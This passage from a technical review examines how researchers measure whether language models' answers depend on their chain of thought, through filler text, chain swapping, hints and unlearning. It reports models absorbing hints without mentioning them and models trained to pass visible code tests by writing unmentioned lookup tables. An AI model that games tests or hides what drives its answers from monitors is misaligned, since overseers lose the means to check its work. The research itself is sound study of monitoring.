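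Word order mattered more on MATH-Hard, where the model must produce the answer itself. In the same setup, accuracy was 11.8% without a chain, 36.8% with the chain's words in random order and 72.3% with the intact chain. The scrambled text still contains the numbers from the working and may contain the result.

These experiments test how a model uses finished reasoning. Shuffling the sentences leaves every intermediate result in the text, so a model reading it can use the results in any order. A model writing the chain has to work out each result before building on it, so the order of the steps may matter much more during writing.

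Shuffled text is therefore a control for word order, not content. Subtracting the shuffled-chain score from the intact-chain score would leave 14.6 points and treat the other 19.7 as if they were unrelated to the reasoning. The Wikipedia passage is a better control for content because it has similar length and ordinary grammar but no reasoning about the question.

Repeated dots can also match the length of the chain, but a long row of them is unusual text that may confuse a model. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* uses a single "..." instead, citing earlier work in which filler without repetition gave more reliable measurements. This replacement does not match the chain's length.

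Even a single replacement sentence can itself have a large effect. Garcia first replaced the answer line with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." Qwen2.5-7B then gave an answer with the wrong sign on 94 of 100 problems. Using a different sentence removed most of these errors.

### Filler that helps the model

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, report that meaningless text raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points. They had 13 models answer at once, without written reasoning, after ten solved examples. In the filler condition, a fixed sequence, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, stood before the answer in every example and every question. It was the same each time, so it contained no information about any particular problem. Five of the models show how much the results varied:

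| Model | Multistep arithmetic, without and with filler | Four-digit multiplication, without and with filler |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8%, 57.0% | 71.8%, 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0%, 61.7% | 96.0%, 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5%, 32.7% | 70.6%, 77.9% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9%, 13.4% | 42.2%, 39.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0%, 9.7% | 69.6%, 69.2% |

An average can hide the effect of filler. Across the seven open-weight models, the mean change on arithmetic was −0.6 points, but four of them gained between 3 and 7 points on multiplication.

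The choice of filler also matters. Qwen3.5-397B solved about 91% of the multiplication problems without filler. A Fibonacci sequence raised that by 1.5 points, while lists of animals or colours cut it to almost zero because the model wrote long texts instead of short answers. The fillers that hurt Qwen3-235B most when the prompt had no solved examples helped it most when the prompt had ten.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found larger gains in two open models. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. The filler helped only when it came between the question and the answer.

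Brauer and colleagues also showed that the models used the filler positions. They took the vectors that later positions read from the filler in one run and inserted them into a run on a different system of equations. The answer to the first system then rose from a typical rank of 236th to 15th among the model's candidates for the next token. The insertion changed 35% of the model's answers but produced the first system's answer in only 6% of cases, so most of the changes were damage rather than a transfer of that answer. Still, the rise in rank shows that the filler positions held information about the particular problem.

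Filler can also help without processing the problem. Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions in Qwen3-235B from attending to the question or any other earlier text. The gain persisted on multiplication without solved examples. The filler may have changed how the model distributed its attention, or the answer's position in the text.

### How helpful filler biases the estimate

Let *A*₀ be a model's accuracy with the question alone, *A*f its accuracy with filler and *A*c its accuracy with the chain. Suppose the chain adds *w* points through its words and *p* points through the extra positions it provides, and that filler adds *f* points. If these effects simply add up, the two obvious comparisons give

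*A*c − *A*₀ = *w* + *p*

*A*c − *A*f = *w* + *p* − *f*

Comparing the chain with the question alone overstates the contribution of the words by *p*, the model's gain from the positions in a real chain. Comparing the chain with filler measures that contribution correctly only if the gain from filler, *f*, equals *p*.

In an invented example, a model scores 40% with the question alone, 53% with filler and 80% with the chain. The chain therefore adds 40 points over the question alone and 27 over filler. If the positions in the real chain also add 13 points, its words add the other 27. But the model may do hidden work on filler only because it has no written working to use. In that case the positions in the real chain add nothing (*p* is zero), the words add all 40 points, and the filler comparison understates their contribution by 13.

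Filler that lowers accuracy causes the opposite error, overstating the effect of the words. If a list of animals cut the same model's accuracy to 10%, the estimated effect of the words would be 70 points, even though the whole chain adds only 40.

Tests that count changed answers have the same weakness. If a model answers 100 questions correctly with its chain, and gets 40 of them right from the question alone and 53 with filler, then deleting the chain changes 60 answers and replacing it with filler changes 47. A rule that calls a chain unfaithful whenever the answer stays the same would label 13 more chains unfaithful with filler than with deletion, even though the model used the original chains in the same way.

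Reporting accuracy with the real chain, with filler, and with the question alone makes the bias visible. If filler leaves accuracy close to its level with the question alone, as it did in Lanham and colleagues' model, comparing the real chain with either baseline gives nearly the same estimate. If filler raises accuracy by *f*, and the positions in a real chain contribute between zero and *f*, the contribution of the words lies between the two estimates. Testing several fillers would show whether the result depends on the choice of filler.

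Filler is also the wrong comparison for some purposes. To measure how much accuracy a model would lose without its chain of thought, an experimenter needs *w* + *p*, and subtracting the filler effect would remove part of that loss. *w* is more relevant to a monitor that reads the text, because computation at the extra positions may not appear in the words.

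## Exchanging whole chains of thought between prompts

An experimenter can replace a chain with a complete chain that the same model wrote for a slightly different prompt, instead of with filler. Pairing each prompt with each chain gives the natural direct and indirect effects, so this design is the closest of all the designs to textbook mediation analysis.

### Altering the problem

Paul and colleagues believed they were the first to use mediation analysis to study how models use their reasoning. They had GPT-4 alter problems from StrategyQA, GSM8K and a set of questions about cause and effect, and removed poor alterations by hand. Each version of a problem then got its own chain. They defined both effects as falls in accuracy from the ordinary case, where the original problem comes with its original chain:

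- Direct effect: the fall when the altered problem comes with the original chain.
- Indirect effect: the fall when the original problem comes with the altered problem's chain.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 wrote their own chains, with these results (effects in percentage points):

| Task | Model | Accuracy with CoT | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StrategyQA | ChatGPT | 69.2% | 9.1 | 15.3 |
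| StrategyQA | GPT-4 | 93.5% | 22.2 | 40.0 |
| GSM8K | ChatGPT | 70.1% | 1.0 | 56.3 |
| GSM8K | GPT-4 | 81.1% | 30.0 | 21.0 |
| Cause and effect | ChatGPT | 58.8% | 27.4 | 21.1 |
| Cause and effect | GPT-4 | 72.5% | 48.0 | 29.1 |

Paul and colleagues take GPT-4's larger indirect effect on StrategyQA as a sign that it reasons better over written steps. But GPT-4 also started with higher accuracy, so it had more to lose. Subtracting the indirect effect from each model's accuracy leaves both at about 54%, close to what guessing would give on yes/no questions.

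On GSM8K, GPT-4 often treated steps from the other problem as mistakes and wrote correct ones, which lowered GPT-4's indirect effect. But it may still depend on chains that fit the problem.

The indirect effect also depended on which model wrote the chain. When Paul and colleagues gave ChatGPT chains from GPT-4, the effect on StrategyQA was only 2.6 points, compared with 15.3 for ChatGPT's own chains. On GSM8K the two figures were almost equal, at 57.8 and 56.3. The effect was also smaller for longer solutions, falling in LLaMA-3-70B from 67 points on two-step GSM8K problems to 38 on six-step ones. Paul and colleagues conclude that models do not reliably use their written steps.

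### Adding a hint to the question

When the problem changes, the exchanged chain is about the wrong problem, and a model may reject it for that reason alone. Hints avoid most of this mismatch, because a chain written for the hinted question still addresses the plain one. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava used three kinds:

- Professor: a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks a certain option is right.
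- Metadata: XML code that gives an answer.
- Black Squares: solved examples with black squares beside the right options, followed by the question with the same mark beside the hinted option.

They tested Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-4B on StrategyQA and two sets of school science questions, OpenbookQA and ARC-Easy. The hint always pointed to an option the model had not chosen without the hint.

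Let *x* and *x′* be the plain and hinted questions, *c* and *c′* their chains of thought, and P the probability of the hinted answer. The direct effect is the average of P(*x′*, *c*) − P(*x*, *c*), the change from adding the hint to the question while keeping the original chain. The indirect effect is the average of P(*x*, *c′*) − P(*x*, *c*), the change from swapping in the hinted question's chain while keeping the plain question.

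The averages cover only questions where the model switched to the hinted answer and its chain did not mention the hint. The 95% bootstrap intervals use the BCa method, which corrects for bias and skew in the resampled averages.

One question asks what kind of electrical path a computer needs. Without a hint, the model reasons that the path must be complete and answers "closed". With metadata pointing to "open", the model writes in its chain of thought that the path must be unobstructed and concludes that it must be open, without mentioning the metadata. To measure the indirect effect, the experimenters remove the metadata, keep this chain and see how likely "open" becomes.

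With the professor hint, the interval for the indirect effect excluded zero in all nine combinations of the smaller models and datasets. Neither the direct nor the indirect effect was consistently larger. The direct effect was larger in Gemma on OpenbookQA and ARC-Easy, and the indirect effect was larger in Llama-3-8B on OpenbookQA and StrategyQA. The metadata hint worked mostly through the direct path, and the black squares mostly through the chain. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that metadata reveals the answer, so the chain only justifies it, while the subtler black squares influence the reasoning.

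They also tested two larger models on StrategyQA and OpenbookQA. With the professor hint, the indirect effect differed from zero on both datasets in Llama-3.3-70B, and on StrategyQA in Qwen-3-32B, a reasoning model. With the metadata hint, Qwen's indirect effects were negative on both datasets, meaning that the hinted answer was less likely when the plain question was paired with the chain from the hinted prompt than with the original chain. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that reasoning models' chains of thought may suppress such hints.

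Zaman and Srivastava also measured both effects on the combined probability of the options other than the hinted answer. The indirect effect exceeded the direct effect in more cases on this measure than on the probability of the hinted answer. They conclude that chains work partly by ruling out alternatives. But if the probabilities of all the options always summed to 1, the two measures would change by equal and opposite amounts and give the same comparison. The difference must come from probability that moves to or from tokens that are not options, such as a line break. Part of this result may therefore be about the answer's format.

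All eight chains that Zaman and Srivastava print as examples end by stating an answer. If the exchanged text included that line, a model could copy the answer from it, as Garcia's models often did on GSM8K. The indirect effect would still show that the model's answer depends on the text, but perhaps only on its last line. Repeating the exchange without that line would show whether the rest of the text also affects the answer.

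### Did the chains really not mention the hint?

Zaman and Srivastava used gpt-oss-20b to judge whether a chain acknowledged the hint's influence. To check it, they annotated 100 chains by hand. The judge had a precision of 36%, meaning that only 36% of the chains it flagged really acknowledged the hint, and a recall of 31%, meaning that it found only 31% of those that did. These figures imply roughly the following counts:

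| | Judge found an acknowledgement | Judge found none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annotators found one | 5 | 11 |
| Annotators found none | 9 | 75 |

Of the 86 chains that the judge labelled silent, 11 (13%) contained an acknowledgement. Such chains made up 16% of the whole sample, so the judge did little to reduce their share. A judge based on GPT-4o wrongly flagged fewer silent chains but missed about as many acknowledgements.

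If each missed acknowledgement raised the probability of the hinted answer from 0 to 1, the chains containing them would by themselves produce an average indirect effect of 0.13. An effect of 0.13 or less would therefore not show that unmentioned hints act through the chain.

The mediation analysis appears to have used a stricter filter. Zaman and Srivastava left out Qwen-3-32B on OpenbookQA with the professor hint because every chain contained hint-related words. The judge had classified 55 of those 84 chains as silent, so the filter must have matched the words themselves. The judge's errors therefore affect the mediation results less than one would expect from its precision and recall. A word filter can still miss a paraphrase such as "the suggested option".

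### Moving a chain across sentence by sentence

Exchanging whole chains doesn't show where in the chain a hint has its influence. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, studied this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on MMLU questions, using a professor hint that favoured a wrong option. The model answered each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it. They kept 40 problems where the hint raised the share of hinted answers by at least 10 percentage points, and for each one picked a chain by hand that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then did the following:

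1. Cut the chain after a given sentence.
2. Place the part before the cut after the plain question.
3. Let the model finish the reasoning 100 times, and count the hinted answers.
4. Repeat for every sentence.

The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. An earlier post about the work, *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, illustrates this with a model that gives the wrong answer 10% of the time on its own and 30% of the time after the first eight sentences of a hinted chain.

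Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". In their account, the hint slightly changes many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider a step. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in hinted chains. If the hint's influence builds up over the whole chain, copying the last line can't fully explain that influence, and a monitor may find no single sentence that reveals the hint.

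Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, used the same method and model on 40 chains that did not mention a misleading cue. When the cue was a false clinical claim, the hinted answer reached 50% probability at a median of 35% of the way through the chain. When the cue only asserted the answer, it reached that probability 72% of the way through. They suggest that false evidence shapes the reasoning earlier. But they had no chains from questions without a cue for comparison, and they acknowledge that the late rise may only reflect when the model normally commits to an answer.

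### The missing second chain

A model that picks its words partly at random writes different chains for the same plain question, and some of them lead to a wrong option even without a hint. To find out what the hint adds, experimenters need to transplant a second chain from the plain question in the same way. Zaman and Srivastava, Macar and colleagues, and Paul and colleagues do not report this control in their mediation analyses.

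The best comparison for *Thought Branches* would be a chain that reached the same wrong answer when the prompt had no hint. If that chain's influence also built up gradually, the gradual rise would be a general feature of chains and not a sign of a hint. Such chains should be easy to find, because the model often gave the wrong answer without the hint.

A replication, *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, comes close to this control. It inserted the 14-billion-parameter model's chains into two smaller models. Some were hinted chains, and others were chains from the plain question that had reached the right answer. The table gives how often each model chose the answer that the inserted chain supported:

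| Model receiving the chain | Kind of chain | Without the chain | With the whole chain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original 14B model | Hinted, wrong answer | 30.3% | 99.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Hinted, wrong answer | 29.6% | 92.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Plain, right answer | 33.4% | 90.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Hinted, wrong answer | 29.9% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Plain, right answer | 36.4% | 84.1% |

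In the smaller models, hinted and plain chains moved the answer by similar amounts. The comparison isn't exact, because the two kinds of chain supported different answers and the original model received no plain chains. But a chain produced without a hint can still have an effect of this size. The replication also found that the source file's 47 problems contained only 38 different questions, so the original results rest on fewer independent cases than they appear to.

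Zaman and Srivastava always took the model's most probable token, so rerunning the plain question would not have produced a different chain. To get one, they would have needed random sampling or a harmless addition to the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor wrote the question. The addition would also have let them measure how often any extra sentence changes the chain and the answer.

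Paul and colleagues needed a different control, because a second chain for the same problem would not reproduce the mismatch between problem and chain. They could have used a chain for an altered problem with the same answer. For "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?", this could be a chain about Mars, the god of war. If it lowered accuracy as much as the chain about Neptune did, the mismatch would be the likely cause of the drop.

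*The Answer Is Not the State* (Liao and Li, 2026) includes a control for rewriting and shows how much difference such a control can make. The study used three diffusion language models, which fill in the positions of a text in a flexible order rather than strictly from left to right. An experimenter can therefore blank out part of an answer and have the model fill it in again. Liao and Li gave the models the correct evidence for a question after most of the writing steps were done. Accuracy was 55.6% when the models then rewrote only the answer and 96.7% when they also rewrote the reasoning.

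In the control, the models received only a message that the evidence was missing, and rewriting the reasoning as well as the answer lowered accuracy by 8.5 points. Subtracting this change from the uncontrolled result gives an effect of 49.6 points, so the uncontrolled comparison would have underestimated the effect.

Liao and Li also exchanged reasoning between runs that had received opposite evidence. The exchanged reasoning moved answers towards its own conclusion by 17.8 points compared with the reasoning written under the current evidence, and by 28.3 points compared with a shuffled copy of itself. The second shift was larger apparently because the shuffled text left the models freer to follow the current evidence. The 17.8-point figure is the right one for measuring the effect of changing the reasoning's conclusion, and the 28.3-point figure is right for measuring the effect of destroying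 its order.

### Keeping only the answers that switched

A hint acts through the chain by changing how often the model writes each possible chain. If *f*(*c* | *x*) is the probability that the model writes chain *c* after question *x*, the indirect effect for one question is

the sum over all chains *c* of [*f*(*c* | *x′*) − *f*(*c* | *x*)] × P(*x*, *c*).

Suppose a model always follows its chain, and its chains lead to option B 30% of the time without a hint and 50% of the time with one. The indirect effect of the hint is 0.20. If we keep only the pairs where the chain written without the hint led to another option and the chain written with the hint led to B, then swapping in the hinted chain raises the probability of B from 0 to 1 in every remaining pair, so the estimate is 1.

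The estimate would also be 1 if the hint did nothing. If the model answered B 30% of the time in both conditions, chance alone would produce a switch to B in 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of pairs. Another 21% would switch away from B, which would cancel out the switches to B, but the selection removes the pairs that switch away. A bootstrap can't correct this, because it resamples only the questions that remain.

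*Thought Branches* chose the hinted chain for its answer but used an average over many runs as the baseline. The rise from 30.3% to 99.3% in the original model therefore shows what happens once the model has written such a chain, but not how much the hint contributed to the model writing it.

For Zaman and Srivastava, the selection also makes the three hints hard to compare. The number of answers that switched varied enormously, as these figures for ARC-Easy show:

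| Model | Professor | Metadata | Black Squares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-4B | 60% | 96% | 3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15% | 47% | 3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7% | 7% | 4% |

The metadata result for Gemma covers nearly all the questions, while the black-squares result covers a small and probably unusual group. If the black squares had little influence of their own, many of those few switches could come from chains that changed because the prompt was different. Such switches would count as indirect effects, which may partly explain why the indirect path dominated for that hint.

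Setting a minimum effect for the hint helps only if the experimenters measure that effect precisely. Linzmayer and Elhadad kept questions where the hint raised the share of hinted answers by more than 20 percentage points, based on ten runs with the hint and ten without. If the true share were 50% in both conditions, 13% of questions would still pass by chance.

An experimenter can avoid these problems by choosing the hinted option before running the model and keeping every question in the average. To study only the questions that a hint affects, the experimenter can select them using one set of runs and measure the effect using a fresh set of chains. These precautions matter most for claims about the hint. Even without them, a positive indirect effect shows that exchanging the chain changed the answer's probability in the cases studied, so those answers depended on the text to some extent.

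### Reporting the fourth cell

Three of the four combinations of question and chain are enough to calculate both effects. Paul and colleagues, like Zaman and Srivastava, leave out the fourth, the altered or hinted question with its own chain, so readers can't calculate the total effect or the interaction. Zaman and Srivastava had already run this combination, because it is their ordinary hinted run.

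The missing cell can change which path seems more important. In this invented example, the numbers are probabilities of the hinted answer:

| | Original chain | Hinted chain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain question | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Hinted question | 0.35 | 0.95 |

The total effect of 0.90 consists of a direct effect of 0.30, an indirect effect of 0.20, and an interaction of 0.40. Mahale defines the mediated effect as the total effect minus the direct effect, which assigns the whole interaction to the mediator. By that definition the chain accounts for 0.60, twice the direct effect. Comparing only the direct and indirect effects leaves out the interaction and makes the direct path seem dominant.

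Interaction could also explain the negative indirect effects in Qwen-3-32B. Suppose its chain ended with "this agrees with the option given above". That line would refer to the hinted answer only if the metadata were in the prompt. Without the metadata, the rest of the chain might favour another option. The indirect effect would then be negative, even though the chain helped produce the hinted answer in the original run. Comparing P(*x′*, *c′*) with P(*x′*, *c*) would test this, because both keep the metadata in the prompt and only the chain changes.

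## Whether the measures agree

If the measures described so far track the same dependence, they should rank models in the same order. The CMI and the load-bearing rate ranked Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B in opposite orders, but on very different tasks. A better comparison applies several measures to the same answers, or checks each measure against something already known about the model.

### Attention masking and gradients

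*Faithfulness as Information Flow* takes the first approach. Two of its measures use attention masking, which stops chosen positions from attending to others. The experimenters process the same text three times: normally, with the answer's positions unable to attend to the question, and with them unable to attend to the chain of thought. They compare the answer probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If *p* is an answer's ordinary probability and *q* its probability under the mask, the divergence is

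the sum over all possible answers of *p* × ln(*p*/*q*).

Suppose a model normally gives option B a probability of 0.90 and option C 0.10. Blocking the chain changes both to 0.50, a divergence of 0.37 nats. Blocking the question changes them to 0.85 and 0.15, a divergence of 0.01 nats. This answer seems to depend on the chain and hardly at all on direct access to the question.

Blocking the question doesn't remove everything the model took from it. The chain's positions have already attended to the question, so their hidden states may hold details that the chain's text omits. A hint that reached the answer this way would count as having passed through the chain.

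The gradient measures don't use masks. A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when an input changes slightly. The experimenters calculate the gradient of the answer's loss (its negative log-probability) with respect to each token's input vector, then add up the gradients' lengths over the question, the chain and the answer. The chain's share of the total is meant to show how much the answer depends on the chain, and the question's share how much it depends directly on the question.

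These shares count hidden information differently. If a small change to the question affects the answer through hidden states at the chain's positions, that effect adds to the question's share. The shares also depend on the lengths of the question and the chain. If every token had the same gradient, a 450-token chain after a 50-token question would get 90% of their combined total, whether or not the model used its reasoning.

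### Checking the measures against admitted hints

To validate its measures, *Faithfulness as Information Flow* compared Qwen3-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, using only cases where a hint changed the answer. Four language models judged whether each chain acknowledged the hint's influence. Qwen's chains did so 89.4% of the time and DeepSeek's 54.3%, so a good measure was expected to rank Qwen higher.

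Both gradient shares ranked the two models in the right order, as did a measure of how uncertain a separate model is about the answer when it sees only the chain. But the divergence from blocking the chain ranked them in the wrong order, and the difference was statistically significant. The paper concludes that this divergence measure is biased and unreliable on its own.

With only two models to rank, a measure unrelated to faithfulness has an even chance of ranking them correctly. The two gradient shares also don't count as separate successes, because a larger share for the chain usually means a smaller one for the question. Small *p*-values show that the models differ on each measure, but not that the difference is related to the use of hints.

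The masking result may be correct. Suppose a model writes "the professor suggests B, so I will choose B". If we block the chain, the model can still use the hint in the question to answer B. The divergence is small because the chain was unnecessary, even though it stated the reason for the answer. A model that never mentions the hint may write a long argument for B and then rely on it. Blocking that chain would have a larger effect.

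Swapping chains between questions with and without a hint has shown that a chain can pass a hint's influence on to the answer without mentioning the hint. Checking whether the chain mentions the hint is therefore a reasonable test of whether it discloses what influenced the answer, but a poor test of whether the answer depends on the chain.

Whether a particular chain mentions a hint is also partly luck. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* sampled 128 chains per question and estimated the chance that at least one in *k* acknowledged the hint. For Gemma-3-4B with the professor hint, it was close to 0.9 at *k* = 16. The paper interprets the increase with *k* as a sign that single chains are often incomplete rather than unfaithful. But if each chain had only a 13% chance of acknowledging the hint, 16 chains would give 1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 0.89. Most individual chains could still omit the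 hint, and a monitor usually reads only one.

One experiment in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* compares five training methods. Models earned a reward for repairing code so that it passed a set of visible tests, and they learned to write lookup tables containing the expected outputs. Under ordinary training, they almost never mentioned the tables in the chain. Three of the four modified methods made them mention the tables much more often, and the same three reduced the question's share of the gradient. The two measures therefore agree across the five methods, but all four modifications were designed to weaken the direct route from question to answer, so the agreement may not hold for models trained in other ways.

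Another of these experiments used arithmetic problems that included a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. The experimenters changed the guessed number either in the question or in the chain, then divided the difference between the two effects by their sum. This ratio has the same form as the CMI but can be negative. It grew more negative under ordinary training but stayed near or above zero under three of the modified methods. This test changes the hint itself, so it is better evidence about dependence than a count of admissions.

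### Replacing the text or unlearning its content

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* also applied two other tests to chains that had not acknowledged a hint. The filler test replaces the chain with "..." and checks whether the answer changes. The other test, which Tutek and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes the model's weights to make it less likely to write a particular reasoning step, while trying to preserve its other behaviour. The model then answers the question without a chain. If unlearning any one step changes the answer, the chain counts as faithful.

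The two tests measure different kinds of dependence. Suppose a model writes that Aristotle died in 322 BC and concludes that he had no laptop. If it gives the same answer when filler replaces the chain, it didn't need the written date. If its answer changes after it unlearns the date, it was probably using that fact from memory. The chain would then be a fair account of what the model knew and used, even though the answer didn't depend on the text.

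These are the results on ARC-Easy with the professor hint:

| Model | Filler changed the answer | Filler left it unchanged | Cases suitable for unlearning | Unlearning changed the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-4B | 531 of 1,181 (45%) | 650 | 711 | 239 (34%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61 of 158 (39%) | 97 | 83 | 54 (65%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 44 of 78 (56%) | 34 | 28 | 25 (89%) |

Gemma comes second on the filler test and last on the unlearning test. The paper suggests that Gemma is more sensitive to the text in its context and that its chains of thought match its stored knowledge less well.

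The middle columns suggest another reason for the disagreement. The unlearning test works only when the model gives the same answer with and without its chain. Those are roughly the cases where filler leaves the answer unchanged, and the counts are similar. When filler changes the answer, which the filler test counts as dependence, the chain is usually excluded from the unlearning test. The tests therefore can't both find dependence for most individual chains, and the two percentages describe largely different sets of answers.

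The rule that a chain passes if unlearning any one step changes the answer also favours long chains. When choosing a training setting for Gemma, the experimenters allowed unlearning to change up to 5% of unrelated answers. If each step independently had a 5% chance of changing the answer by accident, a five-step chain would pass by accident 23% of the time.

In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether training a model to score better on one measure improves its score on others. They sampled several chains for each question and trained three models using the highest-scoring chains, in some runs together with the lowest-scoring ones. The measures included early answering, added mistakes, paraphrasing, filler and unlearning.

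Training on one of the four text-based measures improved another in 45 of 72 cases on OpenbookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA. If improvement and decline were equally likely, we would expect about 36. Training on the unlearning measure improved the text-based ones more consistently, in 24 of 30 cases and 23 of 25. Sun and colleagues conclude that the measures are related but not interchangeable. These counts don't show how large the improvements were. On OpenbookQA, training on a text-based measure improved the unlearning measure by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

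### Probability, log-probability or changed answers

Even with the same model, questions and intervention, the result can depend on how researchers measure the change. Take two answers whose probabilities fall after an edit:

| Change in probability | Fall in probability | Fall in log-probability | Fall in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 to 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| 0.02 to 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

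The first fall is ten times as large as the second in probability, but the second is almost six times as large as the first in log-probability. The first is slightly larger in log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). A count of changed answers would probably include neither, since 0.80 is still a clear majority and the answer at 0.02 was never the model's first choice.

Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, measured dependence in three of these ways. They tested four models on the same multiple-choice questions in eight languages, from English to Yoruba. Their hypothesis is that models rely more on a chain when they can't recall the answer, which should happen more often on knowledge questions in languages with little training text. They estimated how each measure changes with every tenfold increase in the amount of text available in a language. A negative slope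 means that the intervention has more effect in languages with less text. Asterisks mark slopes that differ significantly from zero:

| Intervention and type of question | Probability | Log-probability | Changed answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-word mistake, knowledge | −0.020* | −0.16* | −0.014* |
| Early answering, knowledge | 0.015 | −0.08 | 0.013 |
| Filler, knowledge | −0.014 | −0.15* | −0.002 |
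| Filler, reasoning | 0.021 | 0.08 | 0.023* |
| Paraphrase, reasoning | −0.013* | −0.03 | −0.015* |

The main result, in the first row, holds on all three measures, but the other results depend on which measure is used. A researcher using only log-probability would report that filler does more harm on knowledge questions in languages with less text. One using only probability or only changed answers would find no clear trend for filler, but would find that paraphrasing has more effect in those languages, even on reasoning questions.

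Resck and colleagues describe the measures as agreeing, partly because probability and log-probability rank individual answers almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 1.00. This is expected when most answers start with a probability near 1, because a lower final probability then means a larger fall on both scales. But the averages can still rank languages differently. Suppose that in one language, one answer out of 100 falls from a probability near 1 to a log-probability of −25, the lowest value Resck and colleagues allow, and the others don't change. The average falls are 0.01 in probability and 0.25 in log-probability. In another language, all 100 answers fall from a probability of 1.00 to 0.90, so the average falls are 0.10 and 0.105. The second language has the larger average fall in probability but the smaller one in log-probability.

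Resck and colleagues prefer log-probability because a fall in probability can't exceed the starting value, which tends to be lower in languages with less text. This limit makes little difference to the averages in their data, because the mean starting probability was 0.99 in English and 0.93 in Yoruba. Log-probability is a better choice when the size of a collapse in probability matters, but counting changed answers is more useful to someone who only uses the final answer.

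Measuring how often an intervention matters separately from how much it matters avoids some of the problem. After a one-word mistake on knowledge questions, the log-probability fell by more than 0.01 nats for 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba, but the average size of those falls showed no significant trend across languages. However, the comparison includes only questions for which the models produced a usable chain and answer, which were 97% of questions in English and 35% in Yoruba.

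### Checking the measures against human labels

In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) compared automatic measures with human judgements from FaithCoT-Bench, in which people labelled about 1,300 chains from four models as faithful or unfaithful. They scored each measure by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random unfaithful chain as more suspicious than a random faithful one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a lower score means the measure tends to rate faithful chains as more suspicious.

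| Measure | All answers | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removing single steps | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Counting steps that do not follow from earlier text | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o-mini reading the chain | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Knowing whether the answer is wrong | 0.70 | – | – |

The step-removal and step-counting rows cover 633 chains from two open models. The figures for GPT-4o-mini cover 1,303 chains, but its overall score on the 633 was almost the same. Knowing that an answer was wrong identified unfaithful chains at least as well as every measure except GPT-4o-mini, because 69% of the chains labelled unfaithful had led to wrong answers. Among wrong answers, none of those other measures was detectably better than guessing. Angdembay and colleagues note that the 69% depends on the version of the dataset, and the counts in the original benchmark paper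 give about 52%.

The step-removal measure deletes one step at a time and averages the change in the answer's probability. A small change counts as a sign of unfaithfulness, yet among correct answers, the probability changed least for the chains people called faithful. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that can solve a problem can also fill in a missing step, so it still gives the same answer. A model that argues towards an answer it couldn't have reached may need every step. The CMI has the same weakness when the model can reach the answer from either the question or the chain alone.

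The labels come from people who read the chains, and reading can't reveal whether a model would have given the same answer without them, so the conflict doesn't prove that step removal fails to measure dependence. The annotators probably also knew which answers were correct, as Angdembay and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-4o-mini may have an advantage because it also judges the chains by reading them. Its score therefore measures agreement with people about how the reasoning looks, which may differ from how the model that produced the reasoning used it.

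Angdembay and colleagues then built a test set whose labels came from an experiment. When a model got a problem wrong, they added a hint giving the right answer, and kept the new chain if the model switched to that answer and the chain didn't mention the hint. They compared these chains with ones from problems the model had solved without a hint. Step removal again ranked the two kinds of chain in the wrong order more often than not, with an AUROC of 0.39 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.25 for Qwen2.5-7B.

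But the labels don't reliably separate reasoning that a hint produced from reasoning the model could have produced without one. On a second attempt without the hint, Llama solved 59% of the problems it had first got wrong. The two groups also differ in difficulty, and removing steps is likely to do more damage on a hard problem, with or without a hint.

### Building models with a known dependence

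Experimenters can get closer to knowing the true reason for a model's answer by altering the model itself. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) gave one copy of a model the false fact that Rihanna is a researcher and another the false fact that she is a lawyer. Both copies should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. For the first copy, a good measure should score the explanation "she is a researcher" higher than "she is a lawyer".

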